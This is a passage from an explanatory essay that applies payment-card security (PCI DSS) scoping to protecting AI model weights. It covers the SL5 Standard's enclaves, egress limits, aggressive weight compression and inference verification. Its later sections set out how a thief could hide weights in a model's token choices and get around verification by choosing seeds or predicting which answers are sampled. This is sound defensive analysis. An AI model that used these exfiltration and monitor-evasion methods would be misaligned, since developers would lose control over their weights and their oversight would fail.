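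Many shops display the provider's form in an *iframe*, which shows the provider's page inside the shop's own. Browsers normally stop scripts on the shop's page from reading what a customer types into another company's iframe. But a malicious script can cover the real form with a false one. The customer enters the card number in the false form, sees an error message, and enters the number again in the real one. Customers sometimes report this, or the shop notices during testing. If a malicious script instead copies the data silently, the payment goes through as usual and the theft may continue for a long time.

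Version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022, introduced two requirements to deal with these attacks. They became mandatory on 31 March 2025:

- **Requirement 6.4.3:** The company must confirm that every script on the payment page is authorized, have a method to assure its integrity, and keep an inventory with a written reason for each script.
- **Requirement 11.6.1:** The company must have a mechanism that alerts staff to unauthorized changes in those scripts, or in the page's security settings, as the customer's browser receives them. The mechanism must run at least weekly, unless the company's risk analysis supports a different interval.

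A thief could collect many card numbers in a week, and the Council recommends more frequent or real-time checks where feasible. On some websites, the browser loads a single page and changes its contents as the customer moves around, so a script loaded with the book reviews may still be running at checkout. The two requirements then apply to every view that could affect the payment form, so the shop still has to check most of its website even though it has outsourced the form.

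Merchants complained that the new rules were complex. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council removed both requirements from Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, the short form for merchants that outsource all handling of electronic card data. These merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks that could affect their e-commerce systems (Malone, 2025, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*). Both requirements remain in PCI DSS.

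The PCI Security Standards Council's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* gives merchants two ways to do this. They can use techniques such as those in the two deleted requirements, or they can get their payment provider to confirm that its product protects the page when installed as instructed. In *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes*, TrustedSec, a firm that assesses merchants, asks why the Council removed the requirements only to recommend them again. The complaint is fair, but the second option helps a small bookshop with no one able to inspect scripts. It also makes the shop's security depend more on the provider's word.

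The lighter rules may also apply to larger merchants. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) allows a merchant undergoing a full assessment to use a short questionnaire as a guide to which requirements apply, if its assessor agrees that those requirements are an acceptable way to secure its environment.

The new condition doesn't apply to shops that send customers to the provider's own website. But the Council's 2025 guidance is inconsistent about the scripts that redirect them. One passage applies the two requirements to these scripts, while another exempts pages that redirect customers to the provider.

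An AI developer that confined its weights to protected hardware should expect attackers to make a similar shift, toward the console where administrators approve new inference software and the outside code libraries it loads. Requirement 6.4.3 is a useful model for handling the libraries. Attestation can confirm that a server has loaded the approved versions, but someone still has to decide whether each library needs to run next to the weights.

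## Drawing a boundary around model weights

The bookshop began by listing every way a card number could enter the company. An AI developer must first decide which weights to protect, because weights are harder to recognize than card numbers and the developer keeps producing new versions, some much smaller or less complete than the finished model. It can then look for the machines that hold the weights it has chosen.

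### What counts as weights

A reasonable test is whether an item would let a thief run the model, or come close to doing so. Checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, clearly meet this test because a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model and often includes data that would let a thief continue the training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares common security standards with the needs of AI training centers, describes checkpoints as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. It finds that existing standards don't cover access to them well enough.

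Compressed copies of the weights also belong inside the boundary. Developers often store each weight less precisely to save memory, and RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. A thief may not need all of the weights. Many large models consist of "experts", sections that each handle only some of the input, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It is less sure that 1 percent would be useful, though it says this could change.

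A fine-tuned variant, which the developer has trained further for a particular task, keeps most of the original's abilities. The developer may store it as a complete set of weights or as a small file of adjustments to the original. The adjustments are useless without the original, so they may need less protection, unless the original is public and the adjustments are the only secret part.

Backups count as weights unless the developer encrypts them and keeps the key elsewhere. The key should also count as weights, even though it contains none. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from sending terabytes would not protect the key, which is typically short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

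The developer must also decide which models need protection. RAND excludes models that aren't critical to secure, including any whose weights are already public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) uses the term "covered models" for those that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. The card industry has no equivalent step, since a shop can't exempt some of its customers' working card numbers. A developer that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it high, because covering fewer models means less security work.

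### Finding the copies and reducing their number

RAND considers five environments where a developer needs to protect a model: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs for itself. This list can serve the same purpose as the bookshop's list of payment channels. For each environment, the developer traces where the weights come from, which machines load them, and when someone deletes them.

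The search will probably find untracked copies, such as a model that a researcher copied to another server for an experiment and left there. At SL2, the level meant to stop professional opportunists, RAND allows such copies if they meet the same security requirements as the others. The developer must either prevent copies that don't meet these requirements or search for them regularly, and must keep weights on servers, never on laptops.

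RAND calls centralizing copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. A developer can't restrict access to a copy it doesn't know about. At SL3, which is meant to stop insiders and cybercrime syndicates, the developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make another copy. Machines that store weights or keys must not also run less secure applications.

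Researchers lose some convenience. Someone who used to copy a checkpoint to a spare server now has to request time on a managed one and may have to wait. Two teams that want to change the same model in different ways can't each take a private copy.

RAND's experts disagreed more about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that giving researchers more limited ways to use the weights could ease the conflict, since researchers pose less risk if they can't copy the weights.

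For example, a researcher who is fine-tuning a model could use two functions approved by the security team. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results. The other takes corrections to those results and works out the corresponding corrections to the inputs. Neither gives the researcher the weights. But the security team needs to approve such functions carefully, because a researcher could run even a function that returns one weight at a time until it had returned them all. RAND also warns about functions that let a researcher choose any formula for scoring the model's output, because a skilled engineer could use the scores to work out the weights.

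### Twelve systems at an invented company

Suppose an AI developer runs the twelve systems below. It has only recently started thinking about scope, and all its machines share a flat network.

| System | Why it is in scope at the start | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Holds finished weights, checkpoints and backups | Weight environment |
| Training cluster | Computes on the weights and writes checkpoints | Weight environment |
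| Inference servers | Hold usable weights in memory | Weight environment |
| Key service | Releases the keys that decrypt stored weights | Weight environment |
| Job scheduler | Starts programs on the training cluster | Security-impacting |
| Build and signing service | Produces the software that runs next to the weights | Security-impacting |
| Login service | Decides who may enter the other systems | Security-impacting |
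| Log store | Keeps the records that could reveal a theft | Security-impacting |
| Public interface gateway | Passes customers' requests to the inference servers | Connected-to |
| Coding agents | Write software and submit jobs to the training cluster | Connected-to and security-impacting |
| Small-model research cluster | Uses the same job scheduler as the training cluster | Out of scope |
| Staff laptops | Open sessions on the training cluster and submit code | Out of scope |

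Under the card industry's rules, the company would start by assuming that all twelve systems were in scope. That assumption is correct here because any machine on the flat network can try to connect to the weight store. All twelve therefore belong in the weight environment, including the sales department's laptops.

The company first puts firewalls around the four systems that hold weights or keys and allows only necessary connections. The other eight systems are then outside the weight environment, but all remain in scope. The company needs six of them to do its work. The job scheduler, for instance, never handles weights, but an attacker who controls it can start a program on the training cluster that reads them. The coding agents stay in scope because of the jobs they submit, although a developer might be able to confine them so that they can't reach the weights.

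That leaves the research cluster and the laptops. They don't need a path to the weights, but their current arrangements give them one.

### Separating the small-model cluster

Researchers use the smaller cluster to try out ideas on models that the company doesn't need to protect. That cluster is still in scope because it shares a scheduler with the training cluster. An attacker with administrator rights on the smaller cluster could submit a job to the training cluster through the scheduler, or take over the scheduler by exploiting a flaw in it.

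The company could keep the shared scheduler and restrict which requests it accepts from the small cluster, as the PCI Security Standards Council allows for shared services. Such restrictions can work for a login service, which receives a name and some proof of identity and returns a short answer. They are less convincing for a scheduler, because its purpose is to run users' programs on other machines.

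A separate scheduler is easier to defend. The company makes these changes:

1. It installs a second scheduler that can start jobs only on the small cluster.
2. It blocks all connections between the small cluster and the weight environment, and between the small cluster and the original scheduler.
3. It searches the small cluster for protected weights and deletes any it finds.
4. It gives researchers separate accounts for the small cluster, which don't work in the weight environment.
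5. It tests the barriers before declaring the cluster out of scope.

An attacker who takes over the small cluster can ruin the experiments there and steal the small models. The attacker can still try to break into the login service, so the company has to allow only login requests from the small cluster and keep monitoring them.

The separation gives researchers less flexibility. When the training cluster has idle accelerators, the small-model team can no longer borrow them. Researchers used to move a successful experiment to the larger cluster by changing its settings, but now its code has to go through the build service first. Those who study the frontier model can't copy it to the small cluster for a quick look. If a company pays for accelerators whether or not it uses them, the idle time may cost more than the second scheduler.

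### Replacing laptops with restricted workstations

Staff laptops run email, web browsers and other work software, which gives attackers many ways in. The company can keep the laptops for most tasks and have staff use *restricted workstations* for work inside the weight environment. These have no email or web browser and can connect only to a hardened jump box. Firewalls then block the laptops from the weight environment.

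If the company has 2,000 laptops and 60 restricted workstations, the change reduces the number of staff machines in scope by 97 percent. But the workstations and the jump box are new systems in scope, so the company's inventory doesn't get shorter.

The laptops still have two connections to consider. Staff want to use the company's own model, and their requests eventually reach the inference servers. Customers' computers also send requests that reach these servers, but the Council doesn't count the internet or other untrusted public networks as in scope. Instead, it requires the company to protect its in-scope systems from them. If a laptop can reach the model only through the public gateway, with no more privileges than a customer, the company can reasonably treat it like a customer's computer.

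The second connection is through software. An engineer writes code on a laptop and sends it to the build service, which turns it into a program that may run next to the weights. An attacker who controls the laptop can change the code without the engineer noticing. To exclude the laptop from scope, the company has to treat everything it submits as untrusted and have a second engineer review it before the build service signs it. The second engineer must approve it from a restricted workstation, because otherwise an attacker who has taken over two laptops can write malicious code on one and approve it on the other.

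This will annoy engineers who work near the weights, because they will need two computers and won't be able to paste an error message from one into a chat on the other. Small repairs will wait until a reviewer is free. If the wait is long enough, somebody will ask for an exception, and each exception may put a laptop back in scope.

### The SL5 Standard's zones

The SL5 Standard, the nearest published design, adapts NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It isn't based on PCI DSS, so its similarities to the card rules probably reflect similar reasoning about a similar problem.

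The SL5 Task Force aims to give AI companies the option of reaching RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices don't reach that level, and unless companies change course, they will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, but say this doesn't imply endorsement.

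The standard is still at version 0.1, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. The rules described here come from the paper posted in May. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its web edition on 4 June without changing the version number. The draft mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips, and leaves many ordinary controls for later.

It has two nested zones. The outer one, the *SL5 Network*, holds the systems for developing, training and internally using covered models. It may include several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links, but has no connection to any outside network. The *Weight Enclaves* are inside it and contain the covered models and every system that needs direct access to their weights.

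A Weight Enclave corresponds to the CDE, and the rest of the SL5 Network resembles the card industry's shared-services zone. The outer boundaries differ. A CDE can exchange data with a bank over a secured connection, which a shop needs to take card payments. Thiergart and colleagues allow no publicly accessible systems in the SL5 Network. They have in mind a developer close to automating its own research, whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sale to customers.

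The invented company would therefore have to remove its public gateway. It could sell access to a weaker model from a separate environment and keep the covered model for internal use. That is a big sacrifice for a company that depends on selling access to its best model, and it may be the strongest reason to doubt that developers will adopt the standard early.

Its physical zones are also stricter than the card industry's. Any system with network access to the protected information must be in a *Red Zone*, a room or building that has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, is shielded against radio signals, and contains no wireless devices. It can have windows only if safety rules require them. A *Black Zone* may be in the same building but must have no network path to the protected information.

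A computer in a Black Zone couldn't send the login requests that PCI DSS allows from out-of-scope offices. The invented company would need a second login service for its laptops, and engineers could no longer send code from those laptops over the network. Code and data from outside would first go to a physically separate *staging area*, where software would check them for content meant to harm or manipulate AI models and people would examine suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so this screening remains a weak point in an otherwise strict design.

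The small-model cluster would have more options than the laptops. It could remain in the SL5 Network outside the enclaves, since the standard allows lower-risk models there. It would get more protection than PCI DSS requires for an out-of-scope system, without having to follow the enclaves' strictest rules.

### Working inside a Weight Enclave

Only approved software may run in an enclave. The developer must test it to a standard suited to state attacks, then sign it cryptographically so that the machines can verify it. PCI DSS has a less strict version of this rule for scripts on payment pages.

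Thiergart and colleagues also require the accelerators to check the signatures of the small programs that carry out individual calculations. They worry that an attacker could leak data by combining several approved programs, even if each one is harmless. The accelerator could block programs from running in an unapproved order, or the developer could merge them into larger programs and check those as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and research.

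Interactive coding is forbidden inside an enclave. The card industry, by contrast, lets an administrator who comes through a jump box type commands directly into a machine in the CDE. The ban most hinders researchers who study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, because they typically run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. In an enclave, they would have to write the whole experiment in advance, test it elsewhere, and wait for approval, so a typing mistake might delay them by a day.

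The standard gives researchers more freedom outside the enclaves. They can try out code there that hasn't had full human review, and AI models can write and run their own experiments in confined environments with few privileges. For work that doesn't need the covered weights, the burden on researchers could be fairly small.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and this limit should still hold if an attacker takes over the software undetected. PCI DSS doesn't rely on such a limit, which would be a poor defense for card data. A limit low enough to keep a terabyte of weights from leaving for years would still let out millions of card numbers. The limit works for weights because they are so large, and it fails if the model's legitimate output is comparable in size to the weights.

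Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but must not connect them directly over a network. To move a model between enclaves, the developer would normally have to carry the encrypted weights on physical storage, because sending them out over the network would exceed the limit. PCI DSS is much less strict and allows a company to send card data between two sites over an encrypted connection.

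This rule could make it much harder to train one model across several data centers, because the machines need to exchange updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that machines at different sites could work separately for a day and then combine their results from disks carried between the sites. They also ask for evidence on whether long-distance encrypted links could be safe enough, and say they could reconsider the rule if so.

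The draft doesn't specify how far apart an enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network must be. This is a fairly large omission for a developer planning a data center, who can't tell whether the two need separate racks, rooms or buildings.

### Why a training cluster is hard to divide

The card industry usually separates network segments with firewalls, which may not work inside a training cluster. The cluster's accelerators exchange huge amounts of data over a specialized internal network, called a *fabric*, and any device that inspected this traffic could slow the training.

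The Foundation for American Innovation found that the network fabrics in AI training data centers lack the points where a security team would normally inspect traffic or enforce rules. Conventional segmentation is less useful there because most traffic stays inside the data center. The review covered widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, and considered data centers that have a single owner and only train models. A data center that also serves customers would raise further problems.

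For scoping purposes, the hypothetical company should probably treat its whole training cluster as one segment, because if an attacker takes over one machine, the company can't assume a barrier protects the others. It can still put strong controls at the cluster's outer edge, where much less data needs to pass.

The company should also map the network that administrators use to manage the training cluster. This network is easy to overlook because it is, in a sense, part of the cluster, but it needs its own map because its users and connections are different. Each server normally contains a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart or reconfigure the server remotely. The Foundation warns that an attacker who compromises the management network could spread across the whole cluster, and recommends giving that network the highest level of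 protection.

Thiergart and colleagues protect the fabric by encrypting the data that accelerators exchange and controlling which programs the accelerators may run. Encryption stops someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but it also makes the data harder for a device in the middle to inspect. The approach therefore relies heavily on approving the right programs. It also requires chips with better protection than current ones. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation still relies on the server's main processor.

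### How much of an AI company can affect the weights

A real developer has far more than twelve systems, and an honest search for those that could affect the weights' security might exclude few of them. Programmers write the training software, and other teams maintain its libraries, its testing tools, and the settings of the machines it runs on. At SL2, RAND already restricts access to any code or configuration files that affect the system's security, but gives the whole relevant development team access. At a company whose main product is the model, that team may include a large share of the staff.

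The card industry has also moved toward a wider scope. Version 3.2 of PCI DSS applied its requirements to systems "included in or connected to" the CDE, although companies also had to look for systems that could affect it if compromised. In version 4.0.1, the PCI Security Standards Council explicitly includes all people, processes and systems that "could impact the security" of card data. This is sensible for a shop, where few employees can change the payment software. A frontier developer that copied the wording might end up with a boundary around nearly the whole company, which would give staff outside the weight environment little of the freedom it was meant to give them.

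The size of the boundary depends partly on what the developer means by security. If it only wants to prevent theft, it can limit the scope to systems that could help someone copy the weights. The people who label training data would then usually be out of scope, since labeling doesn't give them a way to do that. But they could insert examples that teach the model to misbehave, so a developer that also wants to prevent sabotage has to include them, along with many outside sources of data. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the weights against both, and they also count research that could help a rival build a similar model as a critical asset. The developer should therefore decide what it wants to prevent before it starts classifying systems.

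Even if theft is the only concern, programmers remain a problem. The best solution is to give programmers different degrees of access, as the SL5 Standard does, and require signed code in the innermost zone. A programmer can propose a software change from a laptop, but the change has no effect on the weights until someone reviews it and the build service signs it. The company can then concentrate its strictest controls on the reviewers' workstations and the signing service. Thousands of other machines still influence the software, but only through a process the company can monitor.

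This answer seems convincing for inference servers. The software that loads a model and returns text can be fairly small, and a company can take its time reviewing changes to it. If a reviewer misses something, the limit on outgoing data may still prevent the theft.

Code signing is less convincing as a boundary for training and research. A signature proves that someone approved a program, but the program may still be harmful, and a skilled attacker can make a malicious change look like an ordinary mistake. Researchers change training code constantly, and reviewers who have to review dozens of changes in a morning will start approving them without reading them carefully. An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can then get code into the weight environment almost as easily as before. A developer that can't review training code as fast as its researchers write it will have to slow them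 down or accept that the researchers' laptops are still in scope.

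## Limiting what leaves through inference servers

An attacker may take over an inference server even if the developer carefully reviews its software. The attacker would then have both the weights and an open route to the outside, because the firewall has to let the server's answers through to customers.

The attacker still has to get the weights past anyone watching the traffic. Even a simple filter can spot weights sent as long strings of digits, so a more careful attacker could use *steganography*, which hides one message inside another that looks ordinary. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and an attacker who controls which one is chosen can encode a little data in the choice. An accomplice with a customer account can then recover the data from answers that still read well.

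### Why size helps the defender

A card number usually has 16 digits, so the 40 million numbers stolen from Target would take up about 640 megabytes as plain text. A company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day sends that much in less than a minute. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take a full day, even if the thief could use all of the traffic.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposed using this difference as a defense. At the extreme, a developer might cap the total data leaving its inference servers at a level too low for anyone to get the weights out. Such an *egress limit* works even if nobody recognizes the stolen data, because it slows down everything that leaves. The hardware limits on the SL5 Standard's enclaves rest on the same reasoning.

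The time a theft would take depends on four quantities:

days to steal the weights = (weight size ÷ compression factor) ÷ (daily outgoing data × share usable for hidden data)

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the inference servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic could copy the weights out in one day. If only 0.5 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data, copying them out at 5 gigabytes a day would take 200 days. Compressing the weights tenfold first would cut this to 20 days.

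Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use nearly the same formula. (Their printed version multiplies by the compression ratio instead of dividing by it, which works only if the ratio is a fraction such as one-tenth.) They also give the defender a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 1 percent, the example works out as follows:

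| Share of traffic the thief can use | Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1 | 99% |
| 0.5% | None | 200 | 13% |
| 0.5% | Tenfold | 20 | 82% |
| 0.5% | Hundredfold | 2 | 98% |

The 1 percent is illustrative, and a real defender's chances would depend on how much the thief tried to take. The table also assumes that a thief needs all of the weights. If RAND is right that a quarter of the weights of some models might provide dangerous capabilities, the harm could come sooner.

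How long a theft must be made to take depends on what the developer fears. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theft lasting days or weeks gives the security team time to respond, while one lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Such a delay is more useful against a business rival than against someone who wants to build a weapon, because a model that can help with that will still be able to do so after better models appear.

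Rinberg and colleagues also consider a thief who takes control of 10,000 servers and leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Such a theft could be over before anyone intervened. The egress limit therefore has to apply to all the servers together. If the developer only limits each server separately, the total amount of data that can leave rises with every server it adds.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a thief can use only the traffic that reaches an accomplice. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief collects data through fake or compromised accounts and that a typical text user receives ten 500-word pages a day. At perhaps 30 kilobytes a day each, ten thousand such accounts would need about nine years to receive a terabyte, even if every byte were stolen data.

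Business customers who run automated software can receive far more text, and images, audio or video would give the thief still more room to hide stolen data. A developer can check the identity of heavy users and limit what each account receives. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that no message leave an inference server unless it answers a request from outside, so that a compromised server can't start sending data on its own.

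### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers already compress their models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly. Brown and colleagues observe that a thief doesn't need this and can spend time and money restoring the model after the theft. Their method replaces groups of weights with entries from a short shared list. They then train the unpacked model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

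The fullest test was on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6 percent. The repair used 1 billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 percent of what the model's developers had used. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

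Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold if the original used the usual 16 bits per weight. The larger Qwen2-7B, which they repaired with only 50 million tokens, scored 48.5 percent on MMLU at about 1.5 bits per weight, compared with 34 percent for a leading method designed for running compressed models and 25 percent for guessing.

Their abstract gives a compression range of 16-fold to 100-fold, but the upper end has much weaker support. On Llama 3 70B, they found that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. But this test measures error in the weights, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that the restored model works. In the same kind of test, larger models tended to compress better. If that holds for frontier models, the most valuable models may also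 be the easiest to compress, though these experiments are too small to establish it.

A developer also has to avoid counting the same compression twice. If its terabyte of weights already uses 4 bits per weight, compressing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only by a factor of three and a half, and the thief in the example would need 57 days rather than 20. Because a thief has no reason to take a larger file than necessary, developers should do this calculation with the most compact form of the model that still works.

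Brown and colleagues considered three defenses. A developer could try to make its weights harder to compress, or periodically change the system so that an intruder has trouble finding them. It could also put a *forensic watermark* in the weights, a hidden mark that helps show where a stolen model came from. They think the watermark is the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust. However, it only helps after a theft, and only if someone can examine the stolen copy, which might never happen if a state ran the model in secret.

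### Reducing the flow

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold model weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. The company expected eventually to set limits so low that a thief who had broken through most of its other defenses would still have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed.

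Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published at the same time, describes these limits as more experimental than most of the 100-odd security controls introduced with them. The company reported one benefit that would be familiar to a PCI DSS assessor. Before its staff could limit outgoing data, they had to find out how it was leaving the company's internal systems, much as the bookshop had to trace its card numbers. Anthropic also saw the limits as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it said might eventually be necessary.

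The limits were part of a program aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. It didn't say how much data could leave, so outsiders can't put its limit into the formula. Rinberg and colleagues cited the same announcement six months later and gave no number either. Anthropic also said it might change or turn off the measures, so the 2025 documents don't establish what limit is in force now or whether it is stricter than the original.

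A limit can't go lower than what customers need, so a developer that wants a stricter one has to send less data for each answer. The simplest way is ordinary compression, and the next simplest is shorter answers. Rinberg's introduction to his later work on this problem starts from Greenblatt's proposal. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed the result using a second language model. This reduced the data to about 3 percent of its original size. In the running example, the company would send out 30 gigabytes a day instead of 1,000, and a thief who could use all of it would need about 33 days to steal an uncompressed terabyte.

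The same researchers also tried to send almost nothing. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger one, in a version of the game Twenty Questions:

1. Haiku attempts a problem.
2. It generates yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a particular step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with a single bit.
4. Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution.

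After ten questions, Opus has sent only ten bits. Haiku doesn't need to send its questions to Opus, because the computer running Opus can reproduce them with its own copy of Haiku. A developer could therefore keep the strong model inside the weight environment and run the small one outside it, even on the customer's machine.

On easier tests, Haiku solved between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that it had originally missed but Opus could solve. On harder tests, the range was 7 to 38 percent. The ten bits were between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer from Opus. At 0.1 percent, the company's 1,000 gigabytes a day would become 1 gigabyte, and an uncompressed terabyte would take nearly three years to leave.

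These results look less impressive next to the control experiment, in which Haiku answered its own questions. The 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Haiku solved 67 percent of them without Opus. On programming problems, the scores were 38 percent with Opus and 36 percent without. On a set of difficult competition problems, Haiku did slightly better alone. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving Haiku more chances to think, which a customer could arrange without paying for Opus. A developer can shorten its answers today, but it can't yet replace them with ten bits without losing customers.

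### Recomputing answers on a separate server

A developer can also check its outputs against a second server to reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use. A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks each token of the output using these probabilities and random numbers. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that produces the same sequence on any computer. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If an attacker has changed some of the first server's tokens to carry hidden data, the two outputs will differ.

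Uncompromised servers also occasionally produce different tokens from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can affect which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues ran one prompt through OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the responses, there was only one continuation. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8 percent, so a developer may be able to reduce these differences by controlling its servers more tightly.

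An attacker can hide data in whatever disagreement remains. *Inference verification* is meant to keep that space small. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the process has four steps:

1. The gateway records every request, the answer that leaves the company, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of these records.
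3. It recalculates the probabilities and estimates, for each token in the answer, how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
4. The security team investigates if too many tokens look unlikely.

The verification server already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, whereas the inference server had to generate them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that hardware processes text this way three to five times faster than it generates it. If so, checking every short conversation might add a fifth to a third to the computing needed for generation. Checking a random sample would take much less computing. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The server must also detect the hidden data, which may require a much larger sample.

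The server labels each token "safe," "suspicious" or "dangerous." A token is safe if small numerical differences could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it was among the model's top choices (the top eight in the main results) and dangerous if it wasn't. The researchers count how many bits an attacker could convey by choosing among the tokens the server would accept. This is more informative than testing a few hiding techniques because the result also applies to techniques nobody has thought of yet.

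The tests covered four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 30 billion weights, and used 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which is the basis for the 200 days in the example. Much longer prompts weakened the result only slightly. However, all four models are far smaller than a frontier model, and a large commercial service may produce more disagreements unrelated to an attack than a laboratory test does.

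The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the researchers must mean gigabytes. A gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte, so at 1,000 gigabits a day a terabyte would take eight days to leave, but the paper gives the time as about one day. In their online summary, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues confirm the unit by describing a reduction from 1 terabyte a day to 5 gigabytes.

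The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest tokens that the server wrongly labels dangerous. The abstract puts it below 1 percent (10⁻²), while the introduction puts it at 0.01 percent (10⁻² percent). The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the graphs show the rate in percent, but the text doesn't confirm this. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at 1 percent, while at 0.01 percent there would be about one false alarm in every twenty such answers.

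### What the verification server has to rely on

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the inference server, can change any answer it sends, and has an outside accomplice who can write the prompts. This is a demanding test, but it depends on several other systems remaining uncompromised.

The verification server must calculate correctly even if whoever broke into the inference server attacks it too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it simpler software and a separate team, or running it on the protected hardware used for confidential computing. The log must match what actually left the building. If an attacker can send one answer and record another, the verification server will approve the wrong text. The attacker also must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, or they could hide data in the others.

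The seed needs protection too. Someone who can choose seeds, or keep retrying until a convenient one comes up, can send information without making any token look unlikely. The paper's basic threat model allows outside attackers to choose seeds, but a later list of assumptions rules this out, and the researchers recommend that developers not let users set them. Developers should follow that recommendation, even if some customers like being able to reproduce their results.

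Even then, verification covers only the text. It doesn't detect data hidden in the timing of the answers, or weights that someone copies from a backup or carries out on a disk. It also can't stop customers from copying the model's abilities through its genuine answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed it for standard generation, in which the model produces one token at a time. Many services use a faster technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The researchers expect verification to work with this technique, but some versions would give an attacker more room to hide data.

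The verification server holds a full copy of the weights, so it belongs in the weight environment, but it is much easier to isolate than an inference server because it only has to send out a short verdict. The invented company would also have to reclassify its public gateway, in PCI DSS terms, from a connected-to system to a security-impacting one if the gateway keeps the records that the verification server relies on, because an attacker who controls the gateway could then hide a theft.

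The developer must also decide what to do when answers fail the check. It could hold each answer until the verification server approves it, which would delay customers, or send answers immediately and investigate failures later. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several intermediate responses, such as generating the answer again, slowing down the account, or isolating the machine. Many alarms will probably come from software faults that the developer would want to know about anyway, and finding them may make the system's computing costs easier to justify.

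### Slow leaks and small secrets

A patient thief can change so few tokens that no single answer looks strange. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a way to combine it.

The monitor first measures how often honest answers contain a token that differs from the recalculated one. Between 41 and 87 percent did, so counting such answers would be of little use on its own. The monitor therefore also measures how close the choice between tokens was. Rounding can easily explain a different token if the two leading candidates were almost tied, but not if one was far ahead.

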